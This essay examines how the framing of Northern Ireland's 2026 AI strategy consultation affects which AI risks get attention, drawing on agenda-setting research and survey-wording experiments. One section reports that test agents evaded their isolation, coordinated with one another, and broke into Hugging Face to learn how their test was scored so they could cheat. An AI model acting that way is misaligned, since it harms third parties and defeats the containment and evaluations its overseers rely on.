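# How the framing of public consultations shapes which AI risks get governed

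## What a public consultation is and where framing enters it

A public consultation is a formal invitation by a government for anyone to comment on a proposal, or to answer set questions, within a fixed period. Governments hold them on school closures, benefit rules, planning schemes and, in recent years, artificial intelligence. Officials publish a paper explaining their plans and a list of questions, read the replies and publish a summary, and then ministers decide. In the United States, agencies can also consult at an earlier stage through a request for information, publishing questions and collecting written comments before they have a rule to propose.

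Whoever writes a consultation paper and its questions has to choose what to mention. Framing means selecting some aspects of an issue and making them prominent through definitions, examples, wording or the answers on offer. In AI policy, much of the dispute over framing is about two kinds of danger. Present harms are the damage that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, fraud and lost work. Advanced-system risks are dangers from highly capable AI, chiefly loss of human control and help with weapons or large cyberattacks.

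Trade unions, equality groups and many critics of government technology stress present harms. When Northern Ireland's government published a draft AI strategy in August 2026, the public-sector union NIPSA called for one that would protect jobs and the environment and keep proper human oversight. *Can Northern Ireland's AI strategy deliver* (2026), a critique on the local politics site Slugger O'Toole, listed automated decisions that had already gone wrong. Officials had to abandon the algorithm that set A-level exam grades in 2020. At the Department for Work and Pensions, software meant to detect mistaken or dishonest housing-benefit claims wrongly flagged 200,000 people. Faulty data led the tax authority to wrongly target nearly 90% of the Northern Irish families flagged in a child-benefit crackdown. None of these failures required a highly capable system. Researchers at AI-safety organisations,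 and some heads of companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), put more weight on risks from advanced systems. Many people worry about both, but a questionnaire can include only a limited number of questions.

### Consultations, surveys and the law

An attitude survey questions a sample chosen to represent a population, so its percentages estimate what that population thinks. Respondents to a consultation choose themselves, so if 60% of them agree with a proposal, that figure describes only the people who responded. On the web page for the Executive Office's *Northern Ireland's Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), officials gave the audience as "anyone from any background", but the people who respond are those who have heard of the consultation, have the time and care enough to write. In the United States, the governing statute does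 not require agencies to verify commenters' identities, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted in *Federal Rulemaking* (2019).

Governments do not treat consultation responses as votes. American regulations must rest on law, facts and analysis and are "not based on voting or popularity", according to Brookings' *How to effectively comment on regulations* (2018). In principle, one well-argued letter about a risk that officials had overlooked could count for more than a thousand ticked boxes, though someone would still have to read it and work out where it fits in the analysis.

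In English law, ministers often have no duty to consult. The duty arises from a statute, from a promise or settled practice, or where it would be conspicuously unfair not to consult, as both sides accepted in the Court of Appeal case *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023). Where the law requires a fair consultation, four conditions apply, which the UK Supreme Court endorsed in *Moseley* (2014). Officials must consult while the proposal is still taking shape, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and conscientiously take the answers into account. Ministers may still reject the answers after considering them.

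*Eveleigh* shows one limit on respondents' ability to challenge the framing itself. The case concerned a 67-page government survey of disabled people, run before a national disability strategy. Some claimants complained that its multiple-choice questions gave them no way to describe the barriers they faced. The Court of Appeal held that the four conditions did not apply, because they require a specific decision likely to directly affect a person or a defined group, and there was not yet a proposal to respond to. Lord Justice Bean added that it was not the courts' job "to award marks out of ten for the design of a survey."

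In *Clifford v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2025), the High Court reached the opposite result on stronger facts and declared a consultation unlawful. Ministers had consulted for under eight weeks on tightening a disability-benefit test. Their documents presented the changes as opening up support, without making clear that many claimants stood to lose about £390 a month or that saving money was a main reason for the plan. The government argued that none of the 1,348 responses showed any misunderstanding. The judge answered that people who wrongly believe a proposal will benefit them may see no need to respond, so nobody learns that they were misled. Similarly, if few respondents to an AI consultation mention a risk, the public may not care about it, or the documents may have given people no reason to think it was at stake.

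Northern Ireland's strategy falls somewhere between the two cases. People have a draft to respond to, but it consists of general commitments and doesn't require any particular use of AI. English rulings are also persuasive but not binding in Belfast courts. A firmer local duty comes from the *Northern Ireland Act 1998*, under which a public authority deciding on a policy "shall take into account" any consultation it has held on the policy's likely impact on equality of opportunity, as the Act defines it. This duty can therefore support a comment about a biased algorithm, but not one about loss of human control.

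### The stages, in Northern Ireland

The First Minister and deputy First Minister opened the Northern Irish consultation on 12 August 2026, and it closed on 7 October. Officials had first drawn up the questionnaire for a consultation to run from 29 July to 25 September.

The scope was set long before that. The draft covers how public bodies adopt AI, so it includes the harms they can do with it and excludes the conduct of the companies that train frontier models. This is a defensible choice for a regional government that mostly buys AI. A scope that included the safety of the models would have favoured risks from advanced systems. Who takes part at this stage also matters. According to the Executive Office's *Screening flowchart and template*, its assessment of the strategy's effects on equality, the Chief Scientific and Technology Adviser wrote the draft with input from industry and academic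 partners. The union NIPSA disputes that it had any real part. Its *Member update public sector Artificial Intelligence (AI) strategy* describes one brief meeting in February and nothing further before the launch.

Critics of other consultations have made a similar complaint about this early stage. In January 2026 the UK government consulted on children's use of phones and social media, offering a shortlist of bans, age checks and curfews. The Consultation Institute objected in *Who Decided the Options* that ministers had defined the problem before asking anyone, and had not explained why the list left out teaching and mental-health support. The institute sells reviews of consultations, so it has an interest in finding fault with them, but that does not affect whether its point about the shortlist is right.

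Framing next enters through the background paper. The Executive Office's *Northern Ireland's Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which respondents were to read before answering, gives mostly everyday examples: satellite pictures of fields, road gritting in winter, and software that helps doctors read scans. The risks that officials raise include bias, digital exclusion, job displacement, data breaches and cyberattacks on public systems. A paper that opened with an AI system helping someone to make a pathogen would have drawn readers' attention to different risks.

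The paper's definition of AI probably did as much framing as its examples. It uses the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is broad enough to cover both a fraud detector and an autonomous agent and mentions that systems vary in autonomy. The paper then remarks that definitions "risk raising alarm bells". It sorts AI by what it produces (predictions, new content, independent action) and declines to sort it by capability, on the grounds that capability changes quickly and that discussing it can alienate non-experts. Both reasons are sensible, but sorting by capability would have raised the question of how capable these systems may become, which is where advanced-system risks come in. The paper also states as a founding tenet that "people prescribe what AI does and does not do in any given scenario", which gives readers who accept it little reason to worry about loss of control.

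Framing next enters through the questions and answer options. In *The Dangers of Pre-Determined Consultation*, the Consultation Institute gives the example of officials who ask whether the minimum age for social media should be 13, 14, 15 or 16, with no option to keep things as they are. Someone who opposes any rise can only pick the age they object to least. An AI questionnaire could restrict answers in the same way by asking respondents to rank five risks that are all of one kind.

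Collecting responses involves decisions about time, format and outreach. The only targeted outreach promised in the terms of the Northern Irish consultation is to equality groups. This is a good way to hear about discrimination, but outreach to people who test frontier models would have brought in different responses.

Someone then has to summarise the responses. Ticks are easily turned into percentages, but free text has to be read and sorted into themes, and the questionnaire's headings are the obvious themes to use. A worry that twenty people raise under eight different headings may be lost from the summary. (The draft strategy lists the analysis of consultations among the jobs that AI could take over, in which case software would make this choice.) Officials also have some latitude in interpreting numbers. The draft cites an Ulster University survey of almost 2,000 people, in which 46%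 thought AI brought greater risks than opportunities and 10% thought the reverse. About 22% said their attitude to AI was neither positive nor negative, and the draft describes this group as "a significant opportunity to influence perceptions", though officials could as easily have asked which risks the 46% had in mind.

The decision comes last. The Executive Office (2026) announced that, after officials analyse the replies, a final strategy will go to Northern Ireland's ministers for agreement. At this point ministers can rewrite a principle in response to one set of comments and merely acknowledge another. Under the consultation's terms, no legislative changes will arise from it at this stage, so its direct effect on binding rules will be small.

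### Three of the questions

The Executive Office's *AI Strategy Public Consultation* (2026) contains fifteen questions. In fourteen, respondents rate their agreement with a principle or vision from 1 to 10, or choose "Do not have the expertise to respond". Thirteen of those also list proposed actions, 56 in all, to which respondents can answer Agree, Disagree or Don't know. These are closed questions, which offer a fixed list of answers. The consultation also has 28 boxes for free comment.

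Question 6 concerns fairness and transparency. Its three actions are building bias detection into AI models, creating a repository of public-sector AI projects, and designing communication materials. Because officials have named a present harm and a remedy for it, a person worried about discrimination can register that concern with one click, and the response will appear in a table.

Question 5, on technical safety and security, comes closest to covering risks from advanced systems. Respondents can support technical experts in oversight teams, public-sector standards, tests of whether a system behaves consistently, and methods for verifying AI systems. The accompanying text in the strategy is mainly about outsiders who might break into a system or alter its data. It does not mention that a system might do something nobody asked for, or that a capable model might help an attacker. Consistency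 tests and verification could be relevant to both risks, but respondents have to make that connection themselves and type it into a box. Because the subject is technical, a worried layperson may well choose "Do not have the expertise to respond".

Human oversight, the subject of question 2, is more ambiguous. The proposed actions are oversight teams, a framework for running them, and plans disclosing where humans can intervene. One respondent may tick Agree because they think a benefits office should not refuse a claim by algorithm, and another because they fear humans may one day be unable to stop an AI system. Their ticks are identical, so a summary could accurately report broad support for oversight without recording that anyone feared losing control.

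So the questionnaire does not exclude any risk. American practice is similar. The FCC, the federal communications regulator, explains that the public may comment on anything in a proposed rule, though the agency usually includes specific questions on which it particularly wants comment. But risks differ in how much effort a respondent needs to raise them and how easily officials can count the responses.

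### An advanced-system risk becomes an event

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a real company whose platform people use to share AI models. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well the agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, could exploit software flaws. The break-in made it much harder for officials to justify leaving the risks of advanced systems to the free-text boxes on the grounds that those risks are speculative while present harms are already happening.

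OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had managed to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have wanted mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. The finer details are less certain because the investigators relied heavily on error-prone AI tools to read a huge volume of records, but OpenAI itself had reported the break-in. METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face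 incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The break-in happened a month before Northern Ireland's consultation opened, and METR published the investigation on 26 August, while the consultation was still open. The break-in is hard to reconcile with the tenet that people prescribe what AI does in any given scenario. It happened in a company's test, not in a public service, and it does not show how likely a far larger loss of control is. Still, AI acting outside its instructions and against a third party is now something that has happened as well as something people forecast. The terms "present harms" and "advanced-system risks" remain useful for distinguishing the dangers of ordinary systems in use from those of highly capable ones, but they no longer separate what has happened from what might happen.

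### Three claims to keep apart

The claim that framing shapes AI policy can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that framing changes answers, so that the same people would reply differently if given another definition or list of risks. A survey experiment can test this by assigning the versions at random. The second is that framing changes the official summary, so that ministers read a different account of public concern. Testing this requires comparing the original submissions with the government's report of them. The third is that framing changes the rules. Researchers study this as part of agenda-setting, the process by which some problems get the attention of the public and government while others do not. It is the hardest claim to establish because lobbying, elections, scandals and events like the Hugging Face break-in also influence governments. Framing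 could change the answers without changing the summary, and ministers could read a skewed summary and still do what they had planned.

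## How agenda-setting research links questions to policy

Governments face far more problems than they can act on. Since about 1960, researchers in politics and communication have tried to explain which problems reach the point of decision. Their classic works are mostly about newspapers, parties and legislatures, so they must be adapted somewhat to apply to a consultation on AI. They offer several accounts of how an official's choice of scope, question or example could affect a rule, and these accounts differ on where to look for the effect.

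### Leaving a subject out

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that the outcome of a political fight depends on who joins in. The losing side tries to draw in bystanders, while the winning side tries to keep the matter private. *E. E. Schattschneider*, a later essay on the book, credits it with developing the concept of agenda-setting as a "conflict of conflicts", a fight over which fights to have. Schattschneider thought that every organisation makes some conflicts easy to pursue and others hard, and called this "the mobilization of bias". SMU's *Schattschneider Reading Questions* asks students to discuss his line that whoever settles what the game is about "decides also who can get into the game."

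Officials decide which issues a consultation will address when they choose its scope. If the scope is limited to public bodies, as in Northern Ireland, a union or a disability charity can see at once why it should respond, but a researcher who tests frontier models may read the title and move on. Even if nobody suppresses other concerns, most of the responses will then be about public services, and officials can truthfully report that this is what respondents cared about.

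In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) started from Schattschneider's idea. Scholars usually studied who held power in a town by looking at its leaders' decisions. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this overlooks "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. A minister who rejects a proposal to license frontier AI has made a decision, whereas in a nondecision the grievance never becomes a proposal. Their example comes from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. School administrators there kept real grievances to themselves because they knew that the town's leaders held rural values and settled everything by unanimous vote.

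A consultation could produce the same silence by leaving out an answer option. An engineer who thinks an AI system should not be in use, but can choose only among ways to supervise it, may conclude that this objection is unwelcome and say nothing.

Nobody can observe something that did not happen, but Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can still observe the latent issue and the rules and customs that suppress it. For an AI consultation, this would mean finding people who worried about loss of control before they saw the questionnaire and asking them why they did not raise it. A lack of comments on the subject would not be enough to show that it had been suppressed. A later critique, *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), argued that the concept of nondecisions fails to separate covert control from a more general mobilisation of bias. In a consultation, one official might strike out a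 question because the minister fears the answers, and another might copy an old template that never included it. Respondents would receive identical forms in both cases, so a researcher would need drafts or emails to show the covert control in the first.

### Making a subject prominent

During the American presidential campaign of 1968, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most, and found that the voters' ranking closely matched the prominence of the same issues in the news. From this they argued that the news media influence which issues people think about, but have less influence on their opinions about those issues. Researchers later extended the idea from the prominence of whole issues to the prominence of particular attributes of an issue. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) say in *Agenda-Setting Research*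 that this brought it closer to the study of framing.

Matching rankings do not show whether the media led the public, since editors may cover what their readers already worry about. Better evidence comes from Swedish research that followed coverage and opinion over time. According to *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), Shehata and Strömbäck found that the public came to see heavily covered issues as more important, but found no such effect for issues that got little coverage.

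Officials make a comparable choice when they decide how much space a consultation gives each risk. Six questions about bias and one about cyberattacks amount to a rough ranking, even if officials did not intend one. Far fewer people read consultation papers than newspapers, so the ranking would reach the general public only if journalists repeated it. It is more likely to affect the organisations that respond and the officials who read their replies, groups that McCombs and Shaw did not study.

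A risk's prominence also does not determine what kind of problem readers think it is. Robert Entman, a communication scholar, proposed in *Framing* (1993) that people use frames to define a problem, identify its cause, pass moral judgement and recommend a remedy, though a single frame need not do all four.

A consultation paper that used the Hugging Face break-in as a case study could present it as a failure of containment. The problem would then be a leaky test environment, the cause would be carelessness at the company, the blame would fall on its managers, and the natural remedy would be a rule about isolating systems under test. The paper could also present the break-in as the conduct of agents that went outside their task to find out how the test was scored. The cause would then be how companies train their models, and the remedy might be limits on training or release. Both descriptions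 are accurate, but readers who accept one diagnosis are already close to accepting its remedy, so a single example may influence them more than several extra mentions of a risk. Entman also cautioned that readers may come away with a different frame from the one in the text.

### Waiting for the moment

Even a well-framed problem can go unaddressed for years. John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy, and in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) described three mostly separate streams. The first is problems that catch officials' attention, often after a disaster or a bad statistic. The second is proposals that specialists develop over years, sometimes before anyone has a use for them. The third is politics, including elections, changes of minister and the public mood. Occasionally a disaster or an election opens a "policy window", in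 which advocates can attach a ready proposal to a problem that politicians now want to solve. These windows soon close, so advocates whose proposal isn't ready usually miss the chance.

On this account, it matters a lot whether a consultation asks about remedies as well as worries. Suppose officials ask whether developers of frontier AI should have to report serious incidents, to whom and how quickly. Specialists send detailed answers and ministers do nothing. After an accident three years later, officials return to the proposal. A researcher who looked for effects a year after the consultation would have found none. One who looked after the accident would probably attribute any resulting policy to the accident, which would be only partly right because the consultation helped officials work out the proposal.

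Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described a more abrupt pattern in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). Policy on most subjects barely changes for long periods and then shifts suddenly. During the stable periods, a small circle of officials, companies and specialists controls the subject, helped by its favourable public image. Opponents break this control by spreading a different image and by taking the matter to a more receptive institution, or "venue". Success at either makes the other easier. The public image of civilian nuclear power in the United States, for example, changed from cheap, modern energy to a source of danger as critics found audiences beyond the agencies that had promoted it.

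For AI, the choice of venue includes the choice of ministry. A ministry for industry will tend to ask about adoption, skills and investment, and a ministry for security about weapons and attacks. Baumgartner and Jones's theory is hard to test on a single consultation because it predicts no visible change most of the time and a very large change occasionally, so either result would fit. They relied on records covering decades.

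### Is attention a fixed budget?

All of these writers treat attention as scarce, but they need not treat the total as fixed, and much of the dispute over AI risks is about whether it is. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes critics' charge that warnings of existential risk, meaning chiefly human extinction, draw attention, money and regulators away from harms that are already happening. This is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to AI catastrophe reduces concern about present harms or action on them. Some of the people accused reply that no such imbalance of resources exists. The two sides also disagree about how far resources are zero-sum, with one cause gaining only what another loses.

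The classic argument that public attention is limited comes from *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), by the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk. They argued that social problems compete for places in the media and other public arenas, each of which has a finite "carrying capacity". *Junk News Bubbles* (2020), which presents a computer model of online attention based on their work, quotes two of their reasons. Prime space and prime time are limited, and people can muster only so much "surplus compassion" for troubles that are not their own. In the model, the visibility of all items always adds up to one, so whatever one item gains the others must lose. That is a reasonable way to build a model, but because it assumes that total attention is fixed, it cannot be evidence that it is.

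Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, put the assumption to a test. With one rival issue, Zhu's equation is:

ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

Here P is the share of the public who name an issue as the country's most important problem, and Q is the share who name the rival issue. M is the amount of news about the issue and N the amount about the rival, all measured in the preceding period. The first product represents recruitment, in which news about the issue wins over people who had been worried about the rival. The second represents defection to the rival because of news about it. The constants b and c measure the strength of each effect, and ΔP is the resulting change in P.

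Zhu applied the idea of zero-sum competition between issues to the American budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991, using 16 national polls and counts of stories on the *New York Times* front page and three television networks. The deficit and the conflict took concern from each other, but news about either increased concern about the recession, perhaps because reporters kept speculating about the damage to the economy. Zhu concluded that zero-sum competition was the general rule, with exceptions, because four of the six relationships went in the predicted direction. But two of those four were not statistically significant, so the rule looks weaker than Zhu concluded. Zhu also acknowledged that the data, which were only national totals, could not show individuals moving from one worry to another.

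More recent research suggests that people may talk less about a problem for a while without worrying less about it. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the pandemic. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19. Media and online discussion of climate change did decline when the pandemic began. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of stress among young people, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

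Attention does not always behave like a fixed budget either. Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026), in *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media*, examined 645.5 million reposts on the social network Bluesky before and after war broke out between Iran, the United States and Israel on 28 February 2026. Among users whose conflict-related reposts had been mainly about Russia and Ukraine, nearly half switched to mainly the new war. Attention to the closely related subject of Israel and Palestine tended to rise too. Some of the attention was new, because many users who had shared little about any conflict also joined in. After three months, part of the shift had reversed. Reposts on one network are very different from government policy, but the result resembles Zhu's in that a new issue takes attention from some subjects and brings it to others, depending partly on whether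 people see a connection.

Suppose a government's list of AI risks covers discrimination, privacy, fraud and lost work, and officials add loss of control. If attention is fixed, total concern about the four older risks must fall by as much as concern about the new one rises. If attention can grow, concern about the older risks need not fall, and people who would otherwise have ignored the consultation may respond. If the effect depends on how closely the risks are related, discussing AI agents that break into computers might raise concern about fraud and lower concern about privacy. Present harms and the risks of advanced systems both involve AI, which is some reason to expect concern about them to rise together, but nobody can settle that from studies of wars and budget deficits.

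The question format can also produce a fixed budget by itself. If respondents have to choose their top three risks from a list, each vote for loss of control is one fewer for the other risks, however worried they are about all of them. Asking them to rate each risk separately removes this effect. Polls about the "most important problem", like those Zhu used, have the same flaw. Zhu pointed out in reply that even when people can list as many issues as they like, they list no more than four or five on average.

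The limits are probably also tighter inside government than among the public. Zhu describes agenda-setting as a filter whose capacity shrinks at each stage, from interest groups to the media, the audience and finally policymakers. A web form can easily fit another question, but a minister's briefing has only a few pages and a legislature has time for only a few bills. So public concern could grow about every AI risk while ministers still had to choose which one to legislate on. They might not have to choose, however, if one measure addressed more than one risk. A duty to test systems before release, for example, could catch both a biased model and a dangerous one. Bristow and colleagues observe that people in the two supposed camps support many of the same policy proposals.

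### What researchers have found in writing about AI

Survey experiments have tested the distraction hypothesis on individuals, while researchers interested in the wider agenda have mostly analysed texts. Bruinsma and colleagues asked who was leading the Swedish debate before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They searched leading newspapers for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023, found 318 that mentioned AI, and judged 74 to be really about it. Three readers split these 74 and marked whether each article's core argument concerned a short-term risk (a concrete problem now or in the near future), a long-term risk (a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence) or no risk.

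Thirty-one articles argued mainly about short-term risk and 11 about long-term risk, while 32 made no core argument about risk. Academics wrote 31 articles and politicians wrote 14. No politicians, campaign groups or computer scientists wrote about long-term risk, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on it. The published breakdown by type of author does not quite add up, but the discrepancies are small. After ChatGPT appeared, articles on short-term risk increased the most.

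The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its definition of long-term risk groups hypothetical risks with existential ones, which was easier to defend before AI agents had attacked a real company. It does show how few people it takes to sustain a theme in a national debate. Short-term risks had nearly three times as many articles in the Swedish press, so the study does not support the idea that catastrophe had crowded out present harms there. It also does not show that academics set policy. An opinion page reflects who writes and whom editors accept, and Bruinsma and colleagues did not measure any effect on ministers. They noted that the important decisions seemed to be happening at EU level, where a debate in Swedish newspapers would have had little influence.

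Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, look more directly at the link with policy. They extend the scholar Sheila Jasanoff's idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared vision of the future that a technology should bring about, to visions of risk. They distinguish three camps and analyse one text from each. *The Problem* (2025) represents people who warn of existential risk, and is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to halt the development of superintelligence. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the investor Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. The *Research Philosophy* (2022) of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critical scholars, who stress present harms and inequality.

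They read each text for its vision of the future, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and its account of how much power people have to change course. They conclude that each of the three camps treats the future as more or less settled unless society adopts that camp's remedy. They then look for similar thinking in government policy. The American executive order of 2023 set a threshold for the computation used to train a model, and they see in this a belief that more computing power means more danger. They find accelerationist language in the next administration's order, and link critical scholarship to the EU's AI Act. In their reading, Britain's AI Security Institute draws on both existential and present-day concerns.

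One text is not much evidence for describing a camp, and the three texts differ in kind, since DAIR's is largely about how to conduct research. The dates also weaken any claim that the texts influenced policy. MIRI published its text two years after the 2023 order, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before DAIR's appeared. Oldenburg and Papyshev reasonably treat the texts as representative of older ideas, but then their resemblance to policy could have arisen in many ways. They say it is unclear whether the ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and suggest interviews to find out. In their abstract, however, they promise to examine how imaginaries "shape governance decisions".

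Researchers can study consultations more directly by reading the submissions. A 2023 study by Bakiner of 302 responses to the draft AI Act, cited by Oldenburg and Papyshev, found that different groups of respondents framed their concerns differently and often disagreed with lawmakers about how AI's characteristics should inform regulation. Careful work of this kind can establish which frames appear alongside which policies, who used a frame first, and whether a distinctive phrase passed from a submission into a law, but not that the law would have been different without the frame.

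### What else could explain the policy

A shocking event is the simplest alternative explanation for a policy change. Scientists' warnings about global warming got little public attention until the heat and drought of the American summer of 1988. Suppose that Northern Ireland's final strategy contains a commitment on loss of control that was missing from the draft. Free-text comments might have prompted it, but so might the Hugging Face break-in, which ministers could have learned about without reading any responses. The break-in might also have prompted some of the comments. Dated drafts would help distinguish these explanations, especially if they showed that officials added the commitment before the break-in. It would also help to know whether similar governments that held no consultation made the same change.

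Lobbying is harder to rule out, because many of the organisations that respond to consultations also meet ministers. If a rule matches a company's submission, a private meeting may have mattered more than the submission. Stronger evidence that submissions matter would be officials taking up proposals from respondents who had no such access. A close match can also exaggerate a respondent's influence. Bachrach and Baratz discuss what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions. For example, a president who sends Congress only bills that it will like does not have power over Congress just because they all pass. In the same way, a campaign group that asks only for what it expects ministers to accept may have no influence, even if ministers accept nearly all of its proposals.

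Ministers' prior aims are the most troublesome of these explanations, because they can account for both the framing and the policy. A government that wants to attract AI companies will probably hold a consultation about growth and adoption and then pass light rules. One that is already alarmed about frontier AI may ask about catastrophe and then regulate it. The frame would match the policy even if nobody had read the responses. Leaders can also act on a risk without waiting for a consultation, as Britain's prime minister did by convening the Bletchley summit on frontier AI in 2023. And the public may adopt politicians' views. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research by Holmberg showing that on computers and robotics, an issue of the 1980s and 1990s, Swedish voters followed the views of their parties' representatives rather than the reverse.

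To separate the effect of framing from that of ministers' prior aims, a researcher would first need to use manifestos, speeches or internal papers to find out what ministers intended before officials wrote the questions. The researcher would then need to look for cases where the final rules departed from those intentions. A survey experiment with two versions of the questionnaire would only partly help, because ministers would still make only one decision, and nobody could observe what they would have decided after reading only the other set of replies.

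## Experiments on question wording and the meaning of "AI"

The claim that framing changes answers is the easiest of the three to test, and researchers have run several survey experiments on it. The most basic choice is how to define "AI", and two people reading the word in a questionnaire may picture quite different machines.

### Two kinds of definition

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook sorts definitions of AI by whether they compare machines with people and whether they concern thinking or behavior. The four resulting types describe systems that think like humans, act like humans, think rationally (by drawing correct inferences) or act rationally (by doing what best achieves a specified goal). *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) used these types to check whether AI researchers and policymakers meant the same thing by "AI".

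They ran two online surveys of researchers in 2019, recruiting mostly through AI mailing lists. The first had 103 completed responses and the second 112. After dropping people outside the field and keeping some unfinished forms, they analysed 98 responses from the first survey and 86 from the second. In the second survey, respondents picked the best of four sample definitions, one of each type, and 65% chose one of the two rational types. The first survey suggested the same preference, but only 18 people had written their own definition.

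Policymakers are harder to recruit, so Krafft and colleagues read 40 policy documents from 2017 to 2019 instead. Of the definitions they found, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen documents made recommendations about AI without defining it at all.

Krafft and colleagues argued that this difference matters for regulation. Definitions that compare AI to humans fit machines that nobody has built yet, so policymakers who adopt one may focus on future systems and overlook those already in use. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that city employees did not count automated number-plate readers, or software that matches faces to police booking photos, as AI. In the 2019 survey, 80% of AI researchers classed the plate readers as AI. A rule on "AI" based on the employees' understanding would not cover plate readers, even though police already had them.

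The difference in definitions looks real, but any effect on policymakers' attention is conjecture. Krafft and colleagues did not check whether documents that define AI by comparison with humans devoted more space to future systems. Some of the documents came from companies and campaigning institutes, which advise on policy but do not make it.

The link between type of definition and type of risk has weakened too. One of their human-like definitions, from the Alan Turing Institute, covers anything a computer does that would require intelligence in a person, which arguably includes reading a number plate. Their example of a rational-behaviour definition, from the European Commission, covers systems that act with some autonomy to achieve specific goals, which fairly describes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

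Krafft and colleagues recommended the OECD's definition of AI because it covers both current and future systems. Northern Ireland's officials also used that definition, but their questionnaire had no question on loss of control. A definition can therefore be broad enough to include a risk without the consultation asking about it.

### What the public pictures

In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans. In one experiment, reported in *General attitudes toward AI*, they asked some respondents which of ten technologies used AI, and asked others the same question about "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". All ten technologies used AI or machine learning. Of those asked about AI, 64% chose social robots and 63% chose virtual assistants such as Siri, but fewer than half chose Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or the recommendations on Netflix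 and Amazon.

The choice of term made a difference for nine of the ten technologies, according to the survey's *Appendix C*. Because Zhang and Dafoe ran ten tests, they set the significance threshold at 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, and the nine results were well below it. Careless respondents ticked fewer boxes, so the percentages somewhat understate what people knew. Even so, an American asked about "AI" in 2018 was more likely to think of a robot than a search engine, though chatbots have since changed what people associate with the term.

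Many researchers deal with this problem by defining AI for respondents. In *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,500 Swiss residents in early 2022 and a similar number in summer 2023. So that everyone would start from the same idea, both surveys first explained AI as software that learns from data and can then make decisions or predictions, giving examples such as Alexa, Siri and self-driving cars. The share who found AI "not acceptable at all" in various decisions rose from 23% to 30%.

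The explanation stayed the same, so it cannot account for the rise, but it may have affected the level in both years because respondents had just been told to think about voice assistants and cars. Baumann and colleagues could not measure that effect because they had no comparison group without the explanation.

Pollsters also have to decide how technical to be. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center told the podcast 80,000 Hours that Pew would not use the term "algorithmic bias" with the general public. She also said that when Pew offers "Not sure" as an answer, about a fifth of people choose it on some questions. By contrast, Northern Ireland's officials asked the public about bias detection.

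### Why Ipsos and Pew disagreed in 2025

In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos (2025) asked Americans whether products and services using AI "have more benefits than drawbacks", and 42% agreed while 41% disagreed. In June, Pew asked how the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% were equally both, according to the trend figures in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

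Ipsos asked people to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of products, while Pew asked how they felt about a change in daily life and offered a middle answer. That middle answer can't explain the disagreement by itself. Pew's result would have been a near-tie, 48% to 50%, only if all 38% who chose the middle answer had joined the 10% who were excited.

In the same Ipsos survey, 64% of Americans agreed that AI products made them nervous, and only 38% that AI products made them excited. So Ipsos also found a clear lean towards worry when it asked about feelings, even though the same sample had split evenly on benefits. The most likely explanation is that many people are nervous about AI but still think it is worth having. The two surveys therefore conflict much less than their headlines did.

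Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?* suggested a further reason. On 30 October 2025, Second Raven put the Ipsos statement to 500 American adults, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking of. Most had pictured tools such as ChatGPT and judged them by their own experience. Only 36% had considered effects on society. Among people who considered only effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits than drawbacks and 10% saw more drawbacks. Among those who had also thought about society, 31% saw more benefits and 39% saw more drawbacks.

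The overall result is an average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

Agree: 0.64 × 62 + 0.36 × 31 ≈ 51

Disagree: 0.64 × 10 + 0.36 × 39 ≈ 20

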